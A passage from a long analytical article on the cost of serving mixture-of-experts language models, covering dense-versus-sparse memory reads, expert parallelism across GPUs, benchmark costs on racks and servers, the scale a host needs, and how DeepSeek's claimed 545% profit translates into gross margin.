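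There are three reasons to doubt the 4.5 figure. First, the paper compares DeepSeek-V3 with a dense model that is too small. It multiplies DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters by k/E to get 21 billion active parameters, then multiplies those by five to get a dense model with 105 billion. But DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, because attention and the shared expert always run. With a q of five, the dense model should have 185 billion parameters, which would reduce the ratio of parameter reads from 6.4 to 3.6.

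Second, reading the KV cache should take most of the time at this length, and the paper assumes this work is the same for both models. At 70 kilobytes per token of context, each new token requires reading about 9.2 gigabytes of cache. With the paper's batches, parameter reads add 2.8 gigabytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.4 for the 105-billion-parameter dense model. The totals are 12.0 and 9.6 gigabytes, so on memory reads alone the dense model should be about 25% faster. For it to be 4.5 times as fast, the cost model must assume much smaller caches or much heavier parameter reads.

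Third, the modelled speeds do not match the inequality. Grok-1, an open-weight model from xAI, uses two of its eight experts per token, so at q = 5 its qs is 1.25 and it should move fewer bytes than its dense equivalent. But in the cost model, the dense model is 1.6 times faster. For Qwen3-235B, the inequality gives a gap of 3.2 and the cost model gives 4.4.

The inequality itself survives these objections, since it follows from counting bytes. The 4.5 is much less certain.

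### Where the inequality stops holding

The inequality applies to batches large enough to use every expert but small enough that arithmetic takes less time than reading from memory. The following calculation finds both limits on batch size for a model with s = 1/32, on GPUs whose critical batch for dense models is 300, as on the H100. It covers only the feed-forward part of the model and leaves out communication and the KV cache.

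One unit of time here is how long the GPUs need to read the experts for one token. With q = 4, reading the dense network always takes four units. Reading the sparse layer for a batch of B requests takes 32 × [1 − (31/32)^B] units, which is one unit for a single request, 3.8 for four requests and 7.2 for eight. The sparse model is therefore cheaper up to a batch of about four requests.

From there the dense model is cheaper to serve. The sparse layer's reading time levels off at 32 units, eight times the dense network's. But once the batch exceeds 300, arithmetic limits the dense network, and its time grows to 4 × B/300 units. At a batch of 2,400 that time reaches 32 units. Beyond that the sparse model is cheaper again, and from 9,600 requests upwards it costs a quarter as much.

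| q | Dense feed-forward step is cheaper between batches of about | Largest dense advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 and 3,800 | 12.8 times |
| 4 | 4 and 2,400 | 8 times |
| 7 | 8 and 1,400 | 4.6 times |

In general, the lower limit is close to q and the upper limit is 300/(qs). At q = 4, comparing all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, including attention, with a dense model of 148 billion parameters gives limits of about 7 and 1,400. Of the set-ups in the previous section, Erdil's batch of 247 is below the upper limit, and the 4,100 requests on Choi and colleagues' 64 GPUs are above it.

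Serving a model also involves processing prompts, and the sparse model does a quarter of the arithmetic in this stage, called prefill. On H100s at $2 an hour and peak speed, processing a million input tokens costs at least 2 cents with DeepSeek-V3 and 8 cents with the 148-billion-parameter dense model. At a decoding batch of 128, the dense model saves 67 cents per million output tokens, so the sparse model is cheaper overall only if customers send about 11 times as many tokens as they receive. At a batch of 1,024, the dense model saves less than 3 cents, and the sparse model is cheaper once customers send half as many tokens as they receive. A coding assistant that rereads long files easily exceeds this second ratio, although providers can sometimes avoid reprocessing the same text by reusing the cache.

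A sparse model may also need less KV cache per token than a dense model of equal quality, because the dense model tends to be deeper and wider. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two such models trained at Ant Group. Ling-mini-beta, the sparse one, has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and performs about as well as its dense counterpart, which has 6.1 billion. The sparse model has 20 layers with four key-value heads each, and the dense one has 28 layers with eight. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 41 kilobytes per token for the sparse model and 115 for the dense one.

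With parameters stored at one byte each, the GPUs read at most 11.4 gigabytes more parameters per step for the sparse model than for the dense one. The sparse model's smaller cache reads offset this once the requests in the batch total about 155,000 tokens, for example 38 requests of 4,096 tokens. By the inequality alone, the dense model would still be well ahead at that batch size. Dense models can use compact caches too, so part of the difference comes from the cache design rather than the use of experts.

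Measurements on small devices do not show the advantage that sparse models should have at the other extreme, when serving a single request at a time. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran OLMoE-1B-7B (1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters) and three dense models on an Apple M2 Pro and a small Nvidia Jetson board. They conclude that the resources needed for inference on such hardware depend on total parameters rather than active ones. One possible reason is that a sparse layer runs many small operations, and the byte count does not include the overhead of each. A provider with powerful GPUs and optimised software may not have the same problem, but the lower limit of the range is still the least dependable part of the calculation.

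### How large q is

The q of 5 in Adhinarayanan and Jayasena's model goes back to experiments from 2022. In DeepSpeed-MoE, a Microsoft project, a sparse model with 1.3 billion active parameters reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.12, and a dense model with the same active size reached 2.34. To convert this difference into a size, the paper uses a scaling law from 2020, in which loss falls with the 0.076th power of the number of parameters:

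q = (2.34 ÷ 2.12)^(1/0.076) ≈ 3.7

A smaller pair, with 350 million active parameters, gives a q of 5.3. The formula raises the ratio of the losses to the 13th power, so q is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.1 instead of 0.076, the first result would be 2.7. DeepSpeed-MoE's sparse models also had 128 experts and used only one per token, unlike DeepSeek-V3.

Newer experiments give values of q both above and below five. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, which matched a 7-billion-parameter dense model with 2.8 billion active parameters, a q of 2.5. They also trained their own sparse and dense models on the same trillion tokens, and this pair gives a q of 7.2. The sparse model averaged 45.5 on a broad set of tests, compared with 44.0 for the dense one. But it led by 16 points on one programming test and trailed by 12 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so q might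 be well above or below seven for a customer with one particular use.

This pair is especially useful because Ling-mini-beta uses 12 of 384 routed experts, the same active fraction as DeepSeek-V3. Even a q of seven is far from reversing the inequality, because the sparse model still has 2.9 times as many total parameters as the dense model of equal quality. The dense model therefore keeps its advantage in parameter reads.

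*OLMoE* (2024) reports that a sparse model reached the quality of a dense model with the same active size after about a third of the training tokens. The sparse model processed 23,600 tokens per second on each GPU during training, compared with 37,500 for the dense model, so it reached that quality only about twice as fast. A threefold saving in training tokens does not mean that a dense model would have to be three times as large to match the finished sparse model, though people sometimes quote such savings as values of q.

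Several results suggest that q grows with the amount of training. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), sparse models with 10 million active parameters do worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion. Ling-mini-beta also started more slowly than its dense counterpart and caught up later. Tian and colleagues conclude from more than 300 training runs that the advantage of sparse models grows as the training budget rises and as the active fraction falls. If so, the value of 5 from 2022 may be too low for today's heavily trained models.

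Theory gives less reason to expect that growth. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in a scaling law, not its exponents. Under those conditions, sparse models would keep a roughly fixed lead as they grow, and q would level off.

Studies also disagree about how sparse a model should be. In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), working at Amazon, found that for a fixed amount of training arithmetic, models kept improving as they became sparser, up to the sparsest they tested, which left 98.5% of parameters inactive for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on models with up to 9 billion parameters, finds that designs can be too sparse as well as too dense. When Sarkar and colleagues accounted for how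 efficiently a real cluster trains each design, they too found a best level of sparsity. They considered only training, and the cost of decoding would give a developer a further reason to choose a less sparse model.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) points to a design that avoids the problem. The researchers trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. Sparse models with about 20% of their parameters active outperformed dense models of the same total size trained with the same amount of arithmetic. Because each token needed less arithmetic, the sparse models could train on more tokens, partly by seeing the same data several times. An equally good dense model would have to be larger than the whole sparse model, so the sparse one would need less arithmetic and no more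 memory reads to serve. However, the largest open-weight models use a much smaller share of their parameters per token, such as 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 and 3.7% in Kimi K3.

The dense models in these controlled comparisons have about 7 billion parameters or fewer. If a dense model also needed 2.5 to 7 times DeepSeek-V3's active parameters to equal its quality, it would have between 90 and 260 billion parameters. Training such a model just to test this would be expensive.

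### Training a sparse model and serving a dense one

Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest, but did not test, that developers use sparsity mainly to save on training, then distil the sparse model by training a dense model on its outputs, and serve the dense model instead. If a dense model can match the sparse one at a smaller size when distilled than when trained from scratch, q is effectively lower for serving, and the dense model is cheaper over a wider range of batch sizes.

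The second training run would offset some of the savings from the first. A dense model with 148 billion parameters needs four times as much arithmetic per training token as DeepSeek-V3, although distillation may require fewer tokens. The dense model would also process prompts more slowly. Distillation therefore makes the most sense for a service that generates long answers in medium-sized batches, and the least sense for one that mostly processes long documents.

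Developers have mostly continued to release sparse models. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka calls the mixture of experts arguably the trick that defined the recent wave of leading open-weight models, with examples including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS, GLM-5 and Mistral 3 Large. The developers' choice is weak evidence about serving costs, because a developer that has saved money by training a sparse model can release it without paying to train a dense one as well. But a host that wants to offer one of the best open-weight models will usually have to serve a sparse one, even if a dense model of equal quality would be cheaper at the batch sizes the host can fill.

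## How spreading experts over many GPUs rewards large providers

A provider with enough traffic can serve a sparse model cheaply by processing requests in large batches. It spreads one copy of the experts over dozens of GPUs and sends every request through that copy, so each expert works on many tokens at once. A provider with less traffic pays more per token to serve the same open-weight model. In benchmarks from 2026, the cost per token is roughly 1.5 to 3 times as high with 64 simultaneous requests as with hundreds or thousands, and the gap can be wider when customers expect fast answers.

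### Expert parallelism, step by step

Expert parallelism means placing different experts on different GPUs. With DeepSeek-V3 on 32 GPUs, each GPU holds eight of the 256 experts in every sparse layer. Each also keeps its own copy of the attention part and looks after its own requests and their caches. A sparse layer then works like this:

1. Each GPU runs attention and the router for its own requests.
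2. It sends each token's 7,168 numbers to the GPUs that hold the eight chosen experts.
3. Each GPU runs its experts on the tokens that have arrived from the whole group.
4. It sends the results back to the GPUs that the tokens came from, which add them up using the router's weights.

The next layer repeats all four steps. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 sparse layers, so producing one token for each request takes 116 rounds in which every GPU exchanges data with the others.

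The main alternative is tensor parallelism, which cuts every expert into slices and gives each GPU a slice of every expert. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, explain that providers prefer it when traffic is light because it gives every GPU the same amount of work. Under expert parallelism, which keeps each expert whole on one GPU, a small batch leaves some GPUs idle and others overloaded. With heavy traffic the load evens out, and expert parallelism works better because it needs less communication between GPUs and less reading from memory.

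### Why more GPUs can raise the output of each

Adding GPUs makes tokens cheaper only if the group also serves more requests. With the same number of requests, doubling the GPUs at best halves the time per step, and it doubles the hourly bill. But each GPU then holds fewer experts, which frees memory for KV caches. The group can therefore take on more than twice as many requests, all served by the same read of the experts' weights.

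The table shows this for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, using the earlier figures: 17 gigabytes of parameters that every token uses, 654 gigabytes of experts, and 0.29 gigabytes of cache for a request of 4,096 tokens. Each GPU keeps a full copy of the 17 gigabytes and its share of the experts, and fills the rest of its 80 gigabytes with caches. A step takes about as long as it takes a GPU to read its whole memory once, so each user gets about 40 tokens per second in every row. The costs assume $2 per GPU-hour and leave out communication.

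| GPUs sharing one set of experts | Experts held per GPU | Room for caches per GPU | Requests per GPU | Requests in the group | Minimum cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 41 GB | 22 GB | 77 | 1,200 | $0.17 |
| 32 | 20 GB | 43 GB | 148 | 4,700 | $0.09 |
| 72 | 9 GB | 54 GB | 187 | 13,500 | $0.07 |
| 144 | 5 GB | 58 GB | 203 | 29,200 | $0.07 |

Going from 16 to 32 GPUs nearly halves the cost, but only if the provider has almost four times as many requests. Going beyond 72 GPUs saves little more, because the experts already take up only a small part of each GPU's memory and each expert already receives about 420 tokens per step. Above 300 tokens, speed is limited by arithmetic rather than by reading the experts' weights from memory.

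Patel and colleagues make the same point about reading parameters. When 32 GPUs share one copy of DeepSeek-R1, each reads about 21 billion of the model's 670 billion parameters per step. Splitting them into groups of eight requires a copy for each group, so each GPU reads four times as much. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that batching can make experts as efficient as dense layers when they are spread over a pool of chips. It advises hardware designers to concentrate on the links between chips and on balancing the load.

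### The links between servers

The links between GPUs matter because expert parallelism moves a lot of data. Each token goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers. If each number takes one byte on the way to the experts and two on the way back, this comes to about 10 megabytes per output token. A GPU handling 187 requests in the 72-GPU group must send about 1.9 gigabytes per step.

Within a server of eight H100s, Nvidia's NVLink connections carry 450 gigabytes per second from each GPU, so sending the data for one step would take about 4 milliseconds. A typical link between servers carries 50 gigabytes per second, so sending the same data takes 37 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 25 milliseconds needed for all the reading and arithmetic. If none of this communication overlaps with other work, the step takes 62 milliseconds, 60% of it spent on communication, and each GPU's output falls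 from about 7,500 tokens per second to 3,000. Choi and colleagues cite a communication share of up to 59% for a real deployment on 96 GPUs.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a rack in which NVLink connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second each. This lets a provider spread a model's experts over dozens of GPUs without using slower links. Such a rack can cost $3.3 million, according to Patel and colleagues.

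### DeepSeek's layout

DeepSeek published the layout of its service in early 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the description. DeepSeek uses separate groups of machines for prefill and decode. A prefill group has 32 GPUs in four servers and holds the 256 experts of each layer plus 32 duplicates, so each GPU has nine, along with the shared expert. A decode group spreads the 256 experts and 32 duplicates over 144 GPUs in 18 servers, so each GPU has two.

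The decode group is wider because keeping the experts busy takes far more requests in decode than in prefill. Separating the two also keeps them from interfering with each other. On shared GPUs, a long new prompt delays every answer in progress. In Patel and colleagues' tests on Nvidia chips, separate groups produced more tokens per GPU at almost every speed.

One group of each kind adds up to 176 GPUs, which would cost about $3.1 million a year at $2 per GPU per hour. DeepSeek's whole service was about ten times that size. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025) reported that it cost $87,072 a day, enough for about 1,800 GPUs at the same rate. The figure comes from the disclosure in which DeepSeek claimed a theoretical profit of 545% of cost.

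### Popular experts slow down the whole group

The duplicates exist because routers send some experts more tokens than others. In *CRAFT*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the load on DeepSeek-R1's experts using 64 Nvidia A100 GPUs and a collection of German documents. In one layer, the busiest expert received about 2.5 times the average number of tokens. In another, the busiest received more than 27 times the average, and the top two handled about a fifth of the layer's work.

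With 256 experts on 64 GPUs, the average GPU has four experts' worth of work. The GPU with the busiest expert in that second layer has nearly seven times as much, even if it holds no other experts, and the other GPUs have to wait for it. On 144 GPUs, it would have about 15 times the average. Zhao and colleagues also found that load balance worsened as they enlarged the cluster. A GPU with many experts usually has some idle ones to offset the busy ones, but a GPU with only two may not.

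Providers can place busy experts on the same GPUs as idle ones, and copy the busiest onto several GPUs. The copies take up memory that could hold caches. DeepSeek's load-balancing software, which many hosts use, adds at least one copy per layer on each GPU. For Kimi K2 on 64 GPUs, that means 60 extra experts per GPU, or roughly 5 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Zhao and colleagues found that going beyond 16 copies per layer hardly improved the balance. By giving copies only to the layers that needed them, they raised throughput by an average of 14% over DeepSeek's method.

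### Measurements on older chips

Real systems fall well short of the theoretical limits. In May 2025, the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, ran DeepSeek on 96 H100s with 2,000-token prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per eight-GPU server, or about 2,800 per GPU. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $0.20 per million output tokens. vLLM, another open-source serving project, reports 2,200 tokens per second per H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, which would cost $0.25 per million at the same rent.

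A more cautious cost model by Mazurek and Schreiber assumes that each of 72 H100s produces 1,400 tokens per second. At $2 per GPU-hour, output costs about $0.40 per million tokens.

These figures cover only decode. LMSYS also reports that each server processes 52,300 input tokens per second, which works out at 8.5 cents per million. If customers send four tokens for every one they receive, prefill adds 34 cents to the cost of each million output tokens, which is more than decoding cost in the LMSYS test.

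Patel and colleagues estimate much higher costs, up to $0.23 per million input tokens and $2.96 per million output tokens, for a host that runs DeepSeek-R1 on H200s at about 35 tokens per second per user. Their benchmark uses longer prompts and does not reuse caches between requests. The estimates describe different services, and their decoding costs span a fifteenfold range, so no single one gives the cost of a DeepSeek token.

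*MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Peking University, goes further than DeepSeek by putting attention and experts on different GPUs. Many attention GPUs feed one set of experts, and the batch moves back and forth in parts so that neither side has to wait for the other. On Nvidia chips one generation older than the H100, the system produced 1.28 times as many tokens per GPU as Nvidia's serving software for models that fit on one server, and 1.9 times as many for a 317-billion-parameter model that needed two servers. With a cheaper mix of chips, it produced up to 1.86 times as many tokens per unit of hardware cost, a saving of up to 46%. But the tests allowed 150 milliseconds per token, so a user might get only seven tokens per second, which makes the results better evidence about bulk processing than about chatbots.

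### Racks against ordinary servers

The most useful recent evidence comes from InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX), an independent public benchmark series run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, although Nvidia lends hardware and its engineers help tune the software. SemiAnalysis's *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, dated 22 May 2026, compares GB200 racks with ordinary eight-GPU B200 servers connected by Ethernet. It gives the costs below for prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each. These costs are per million tokens of input and output combined, so they are not comparable with the output prices above.

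| Tokens per second for each user | Rack (GB200) | Servers (B200) | Server cost relative to rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.044 | $0.044 | 1.01 |
| 60 | $0.056 | $0.059 | 1.06 |
| 100 | $0.091 | $0.178 | 1.96 |
| 125 | $0.149 | $0.576 | 3.87 |
| 175 | $0.743 | $1.264 | 1.70 |
| 250 | $3.296 | $2.807 | 0.85 |

The rack has no real advantage for slow service, because batches are large and steps are long enough for the servers to overlap most of their communication with other work. At 125 tokens per second there is too little time for that, and the slow links put the servers at almost a fourfold disadvantage. At 250 tokens per second, the batches are too small to fill even the slow links, so the rack's extra cost brings no benefit.

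The speeds at which the rack has an advantage vary between tests. In Patel and colleagues' results from February 2026, also for DeepSeek-R1, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as much as a B200 at 60 tokens per second, but the rack had almost no advantage at 130. The software and test conditions evidently matter as much as the network. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving recent Kimi models at 64 tokens per second costs $0.06 per million tokens on the rack and $0.13 on servers. At 103 tokens per second, the servers are slightly cheaper.

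Some results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show servers costing less per token than racks. For the long conversations typical of coding agents, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* finds the newer GB300 rack 54% more expensive per token than B200 servers at 50 tokens per second. Most of that difference comes from the chip, because B300 servers, which are of the same generation as the rack, are also 47% more expensive than B200 servers. For more ordinary requests at 200 tokens per second, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists $2.10 for the GB300 rack and $1.41 for B300 servers. Smaller models gain less from a rack. For MiniMax's 230-billion-parameter model, SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* shows that a rack saves about a fifth at the slowest of three speeds and less than a tenth at the fastest.

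Marketing materials cite larger gains. Bacudo (2026), in *NVIDIA touts GB300 to slash AI agent inference costs*, reports Nvidia's claim of up to 35 times lower cost per token than with the H100's generation. Nvidia took the data from SemiAnalysis, and Patel and colleagues themselves find gains of 10 to 65 times depending on speed. But the comparison combines the effect of the larger network with those of newer chips and four-bit parameters. *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, by the consultancy Signal65, claims that the rack costs as little as a fifteenth of the alternatives, but this also describes the most favourable case. In the table above, which compares chips of one generation running the same software, the gap is never more than fourfold.

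Fast networks may not need to be so expensive. Choi and colleagues modelled clusters of 64 chips without switches, in which each chip connects directly to some of the others, as in Google's TPU clusters. Each chip produced fewer tokens, but the network was cheap enough that tokens per dollar rose by 21% to 56%. Going from 64 to 256 chips lowered tokens per dollar when users could wait 40 milliseconds or more per token, because the extra communication outweighed any savings in reading.

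### How much traffic a host needs

The minimum efficient scale is the output at which average cost stops falling. A few big providers can undercut everyone else if this output is a large share of the market, but many hosts can produce at about the same cost if it is a small share.

Based on the May 2026 benchmark, a DeepSeek-R1 host that promises each user at least 40 tokens per second could use 24 GPUs of a GB200 rack, eight for prefill and 16 for decode. With about 4,300 requests in progress, this set-up processes 304,000 tokens per second at 4.9 cents per million. Handling nearly four times as many requests on 32 GPUs would lower the cost to 4.2 cents, but each user's speed would fall to 18 tokens per second. A host that keeps its promise therefore has little to gain from growing further, and can serve more customers with a second copy of the same set-up.

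The minimum efficient scale is then about 13 million requests a day, or 26 billion tokens, half of them output. The GPUs cost $1,270 a day at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.21 per GPU-hour. A host with half the traffic on the same GPUs pays almost 10 cents per million tokens, and one with a tenth pays about 49 cents.

A small host would do better with fewer GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, from spring 2026, includes a test with 64 simultaneous requests at 29 tokens per second. The article describes a pool of 16 B200s, but the published speeds are consistent only if the test used four. At $1.95 per GPU-hour, four B200s cost 13 cents per million tokens. The rack costs 9 cents with 512 requests and 5 cents with 4,096. The last figure is too favourable to the rack, because at the reported output many of those requests must have been waiting for their first token. A host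 with 64 requests at a time therefore pays between 1.5 and 2.8 times as much per token as its large competitors. With only four requests at a time, it would pay 62 cents per million tokens.

26 billion tokens a day is not much compared with the whole market. Choi and colleagues cite more than 250 million tokens per second for OpenAI alone, about 800 times the output of those 24 GPUs. Demand of that size would leave room for hundreds of efficient hosts.

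But a host needs this traffic for each model it offers, since requests for Kimi cannot be batched with requests for DeepSeek. It also needs the traffic around the clock, or another use for the GPUs at night. The estimate covers only hardware, and ten engineers at a hypothetical $300,000 a year each would cost more than six times as much as the 24 GPUs. A large provider can spread that expense over many copies of the set-up, so a small host may find hiring the engineers harder than getting the GPUs.

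### Open software, rented clusters and pooled demand

Open-source software removes much of that obstacle. LMSYS set out to match the performance of DeepSeek's own system and published its method about two months after DeepSeek's disclosure. vLLM includes DeepSeek's rules for balancing experts, including the use of duplicates. SGLang could run DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release, according to LMSYS (2026). Engineers spent thousands of hours tuning that model, but SemiAnalysis notes that most of the improvements went into the public versions of SGLang and vLLM, where any host can use them. For a host that wants to start small, vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* gives a single command that runs R1 on one server with eight H200s.

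Large developers may have better private software, but they probably don't have a fundamentally different method. Patel and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spread experts widely and separate prefill from decode, and that hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks do the same. Open software does less to narrow the gap on other chips. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that AMD's software handled each of the main techniques reasonably well but performed poorly when a host combined them with four-bit parameters.

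Hosts can also rent the hardware. The 96 H100s in the LMSYS test belonged to a cloud company, Atlas Cloud, and at $2 an hour each, renting all of them would cost $192 an hour. A host that rents by the hour can try a large deployment without buying a rack, and end it if customers stay away.

Routing services help with the remaining problem, finding enough requests. OpenRouter, for example, lists competing hosts of the same open-weight model with their prices and speeds, and forwards customers' requests to them. A new host can fill its batches this way without a sales team or a well-known name. But the service also splits demand for each model among many hosts, so it helps most when customers choose mainly by price and the cheapest hosts get most of the traffic. On Patel and colleagues' list for DeepSeek-R1, the typical host delivered about 35 tokens per second, a speed at which racks and servers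 hardly differed in the May benchmark.

### Why speed promises hurt small hosts

Every provider that promises fast answers must use smaller batches. In a test described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output per GPU from 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. A large provider can reduce this effect by spreading the experts over more GPUs, but a small host cannot fill such a cluster. Each GPU then has less to read per step and can process a bigger batch within the same deadline. In Choi and colleagues' model, going from 64 to 256 chips raised tokens per dollar in some cases with tight deadlines, but lowered it when users could wait.

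Small hosts also need proportionally more spare capacity. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress varies by roughly the square root of its average. A host with an average of 100 requests in progress needs room for about 131, or 31% more, to maintain its promised speed 99.9% of the time. One with an average of 10,000 needs only 3% more. Daily peaks affect both, but a large provider with customers in many time zones can even out some of them. A small host that doesn't promise a speed could instead let answers slow down for a few seconds when it is busy.

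At the highest speeds, scale matters less again. TileRT, a program designed for speed, reached 340 tokens per second with the sparse model GLM-5 on a single server of eight B200s, almost twice the best previous result on a rack. It handles only one request per server at a time, so a large provider can't use its extra traffic to fill a batch. A small host could offer the same speed, but it would have to charge each customer enough to pay for eight GPUs.

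## How serving cost turns into a profit margin

The same cluster can earn a high margin or lose money, depending on how much of its output the provider sells and at what price. Anthropic's accounts imply that it kept about 85% of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2026, compared with about 12% a year earlier. Sparse models may have contributed to that rise, but no company's accounts separate their effect from the effects of prices, fuller clusters and better hardware.

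### The margin formula

For a provider that rents its GPUs,

gross margin = 1 − H ÷ (P × T × u)

H is the cost of one GPU for an hour. T is the number of output tokens, in millions, that the GPU could produce in that hour at full load, allowing for the time it spends processing prompts. The provider sells a share u of this capacity and collects P dollars per million output tokens, including what customers pay for the accompanying input.

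Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour and can produce 2,000 tokens per second, or 7.2 million an hour, and the provider collects $1 per million tokens. A busy cluster that sells 90% of its capacity earns $6.48 per GPU-hour, a gross margin of 69%. A half-idle cluster earns $3.60, a margin of 44%. The provider breaks even when it sells 28% of its capacity. The table shows how changing one of the other numbers affects both clusters.

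| Change | Busy cluster (u = 90%) | Half-idle cluster (u = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 44% |
| Price halves | 38% | –11% |
| Output per GPU doubles | 85% | 72% |
| Price halves and output doubles | 69% | 44% |
| GPU-hour costs 50% more | 54% | 17% |

A half-idle cluster usually runs smaller batches rather than standing idle for half the day, and each step takes nearly as long as it would with a full batch. A provider can reduce the waste by returning rented GPUs or using them for research while customers are asleep.

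### What a provider collects per token

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a November 2026 profile of the company, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Sonnet, and Fable 5.1 five times as much. These list prices are only a starting point for P, because several kinds of discount and some surcharges change what Anthropic collects.

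Cached input is text that the system has already processed, such as a long file that a coding assistant sends again with every question. The provider stores the KV cache and charges less for reusing it. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged 55 cents per million tokens of fresh input to its R1 model and 14 cents for cached input. If a million tokens of fresh input cost 14 cents to process and the same amount of cached input cost one cent, DeepSeek would earn 41 cents on the fresh input and 13 cents on the cached input. Caching would reduce the gross profit per token but raise the margin from 75% to 93%. It also frees GPU time, but the provider benefits from that only if it has other requests to process.

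Providers offer batch discounts for work that can wait. These discounts lower the average price but can raise the margin by filling capacity that would otherwise sit idle. If the provider running the half-idle cluster above sells another 40% of the cluster's capacity at half price, the average price falls from $1 to 78 cents per million tokens. Revenue per GPU-hour rises from $3.60 to $5.04, and the margin rises from 44% to 60%.

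Fast-response tiers work the other way, raising the price and lowering T. The service mentioned earlier charges six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. On the GB200 rack in the May 2026 benchmark, increasing each user's speed from 25 to 60 tokens per second raised the cost per token by about a quarter, while increasing it from 100 to 250 raised the cost 36-fold. A sixfold price would far more than cover the first cost increase but fall far short of the second.

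With a subscription, revenue per token depends on how much each customer uses. Anthropic's Pro plan costs $20 a month. If serving costs 15% of the list price, a subscriber who uses $60 worth of tokens at list prices leaves a margin of 55%, and one who uses more than $133 worth costs more to serve than the $20 fee. Usage limits keep the heaviest users from going much further. According to Sacra, subscriptions made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the other 79% came from customers who pay by usage.

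Free use brings in no revenue but takes up capacity. If 30% of the busy cluster's tokens go to free users, its margin drops from 69% to 56%. But a company could treat the cost of free use as marketing, since it attracts paying customers, and leave it out of the cost of revenue. It would then report a 69% margin again, although its cash and operating profit would be unchanged.

### DeepSeek's 545%

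In early 2025, DeepSeek published the token counts, GPU use and prices for one day of its service. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek's models processed 608 billion input tokens in 24 hours, 56.3% of them from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. The service used an average of 1,814 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. That is about 227 servers with eight GPUs each. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the GPUs cost $87,072 for the day.

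DeepSeek then calculated what it would have earned if it had charged R1's prices for every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reproduces those prices, from which the revenue follows:

| Type of token | Tokens | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | about $48,000 |
| Fresh input | 266 billion | $0.55 | about $146,000 |
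| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | about $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,027 |

The theoretical profit is $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. Gross margin is profit divided by revenue, so here it is $474,955 ÷ $562,027, or 84.5%. In general, a profit-to-cost ratio of r corresponds to a gross margin of r ÷ (1 + r). Gross margin cannot exceed 100%, so a "profit margin of 545%" is impossible in the usual sense.

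The cost can also be split between input and output. DeepSeek reported about 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill server and 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode server. At those rates, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, which matches the total. Output therefore cost about 30 cents per million tokens, and input about 6 cents, or 14 cents if only uncached input is counted. The R1 price for output was seven times its cost.

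DeepSeek said that its real revenue was much lower than the theoretical figure. It charged less for V3 than for R1, gave night-time discounts, and did not charge for its website and app. It did not publish how much these reduced revenue. If half of the tokens had been free and the rest had sold for an average of half the R1 price, revenue would have been about $140,500 and the gross margin 38%. DeepSeek had to collect about 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover the GPU bill.

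The cost is also partly an assumption. DeepSeek used the rental price of a GPU rather than its own expenses. Lee, in *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, puts long-term rents for H100s at the time at about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour, which gives a theoretical margin of between 81% and 86%. Lee also notes that the service used up to 2,224 GPUs at its peak. DeepSeek moved spare machines to research and training at night, so the $87,072 covers only the GPUs in use. A host with no other use for the spare machines would have had to pay for all 2,224 GPUs around the clock, which lowers the theoretical margin to 81%.

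An outside test a few months later supported the low cost. LMSYS ran the test on 96 H100s, and its cost came to 20 cents per million output tokens, which LMSYS put at about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged for its chat model. That would leave a margin of about 80% on output, before the cost of input and idle time.

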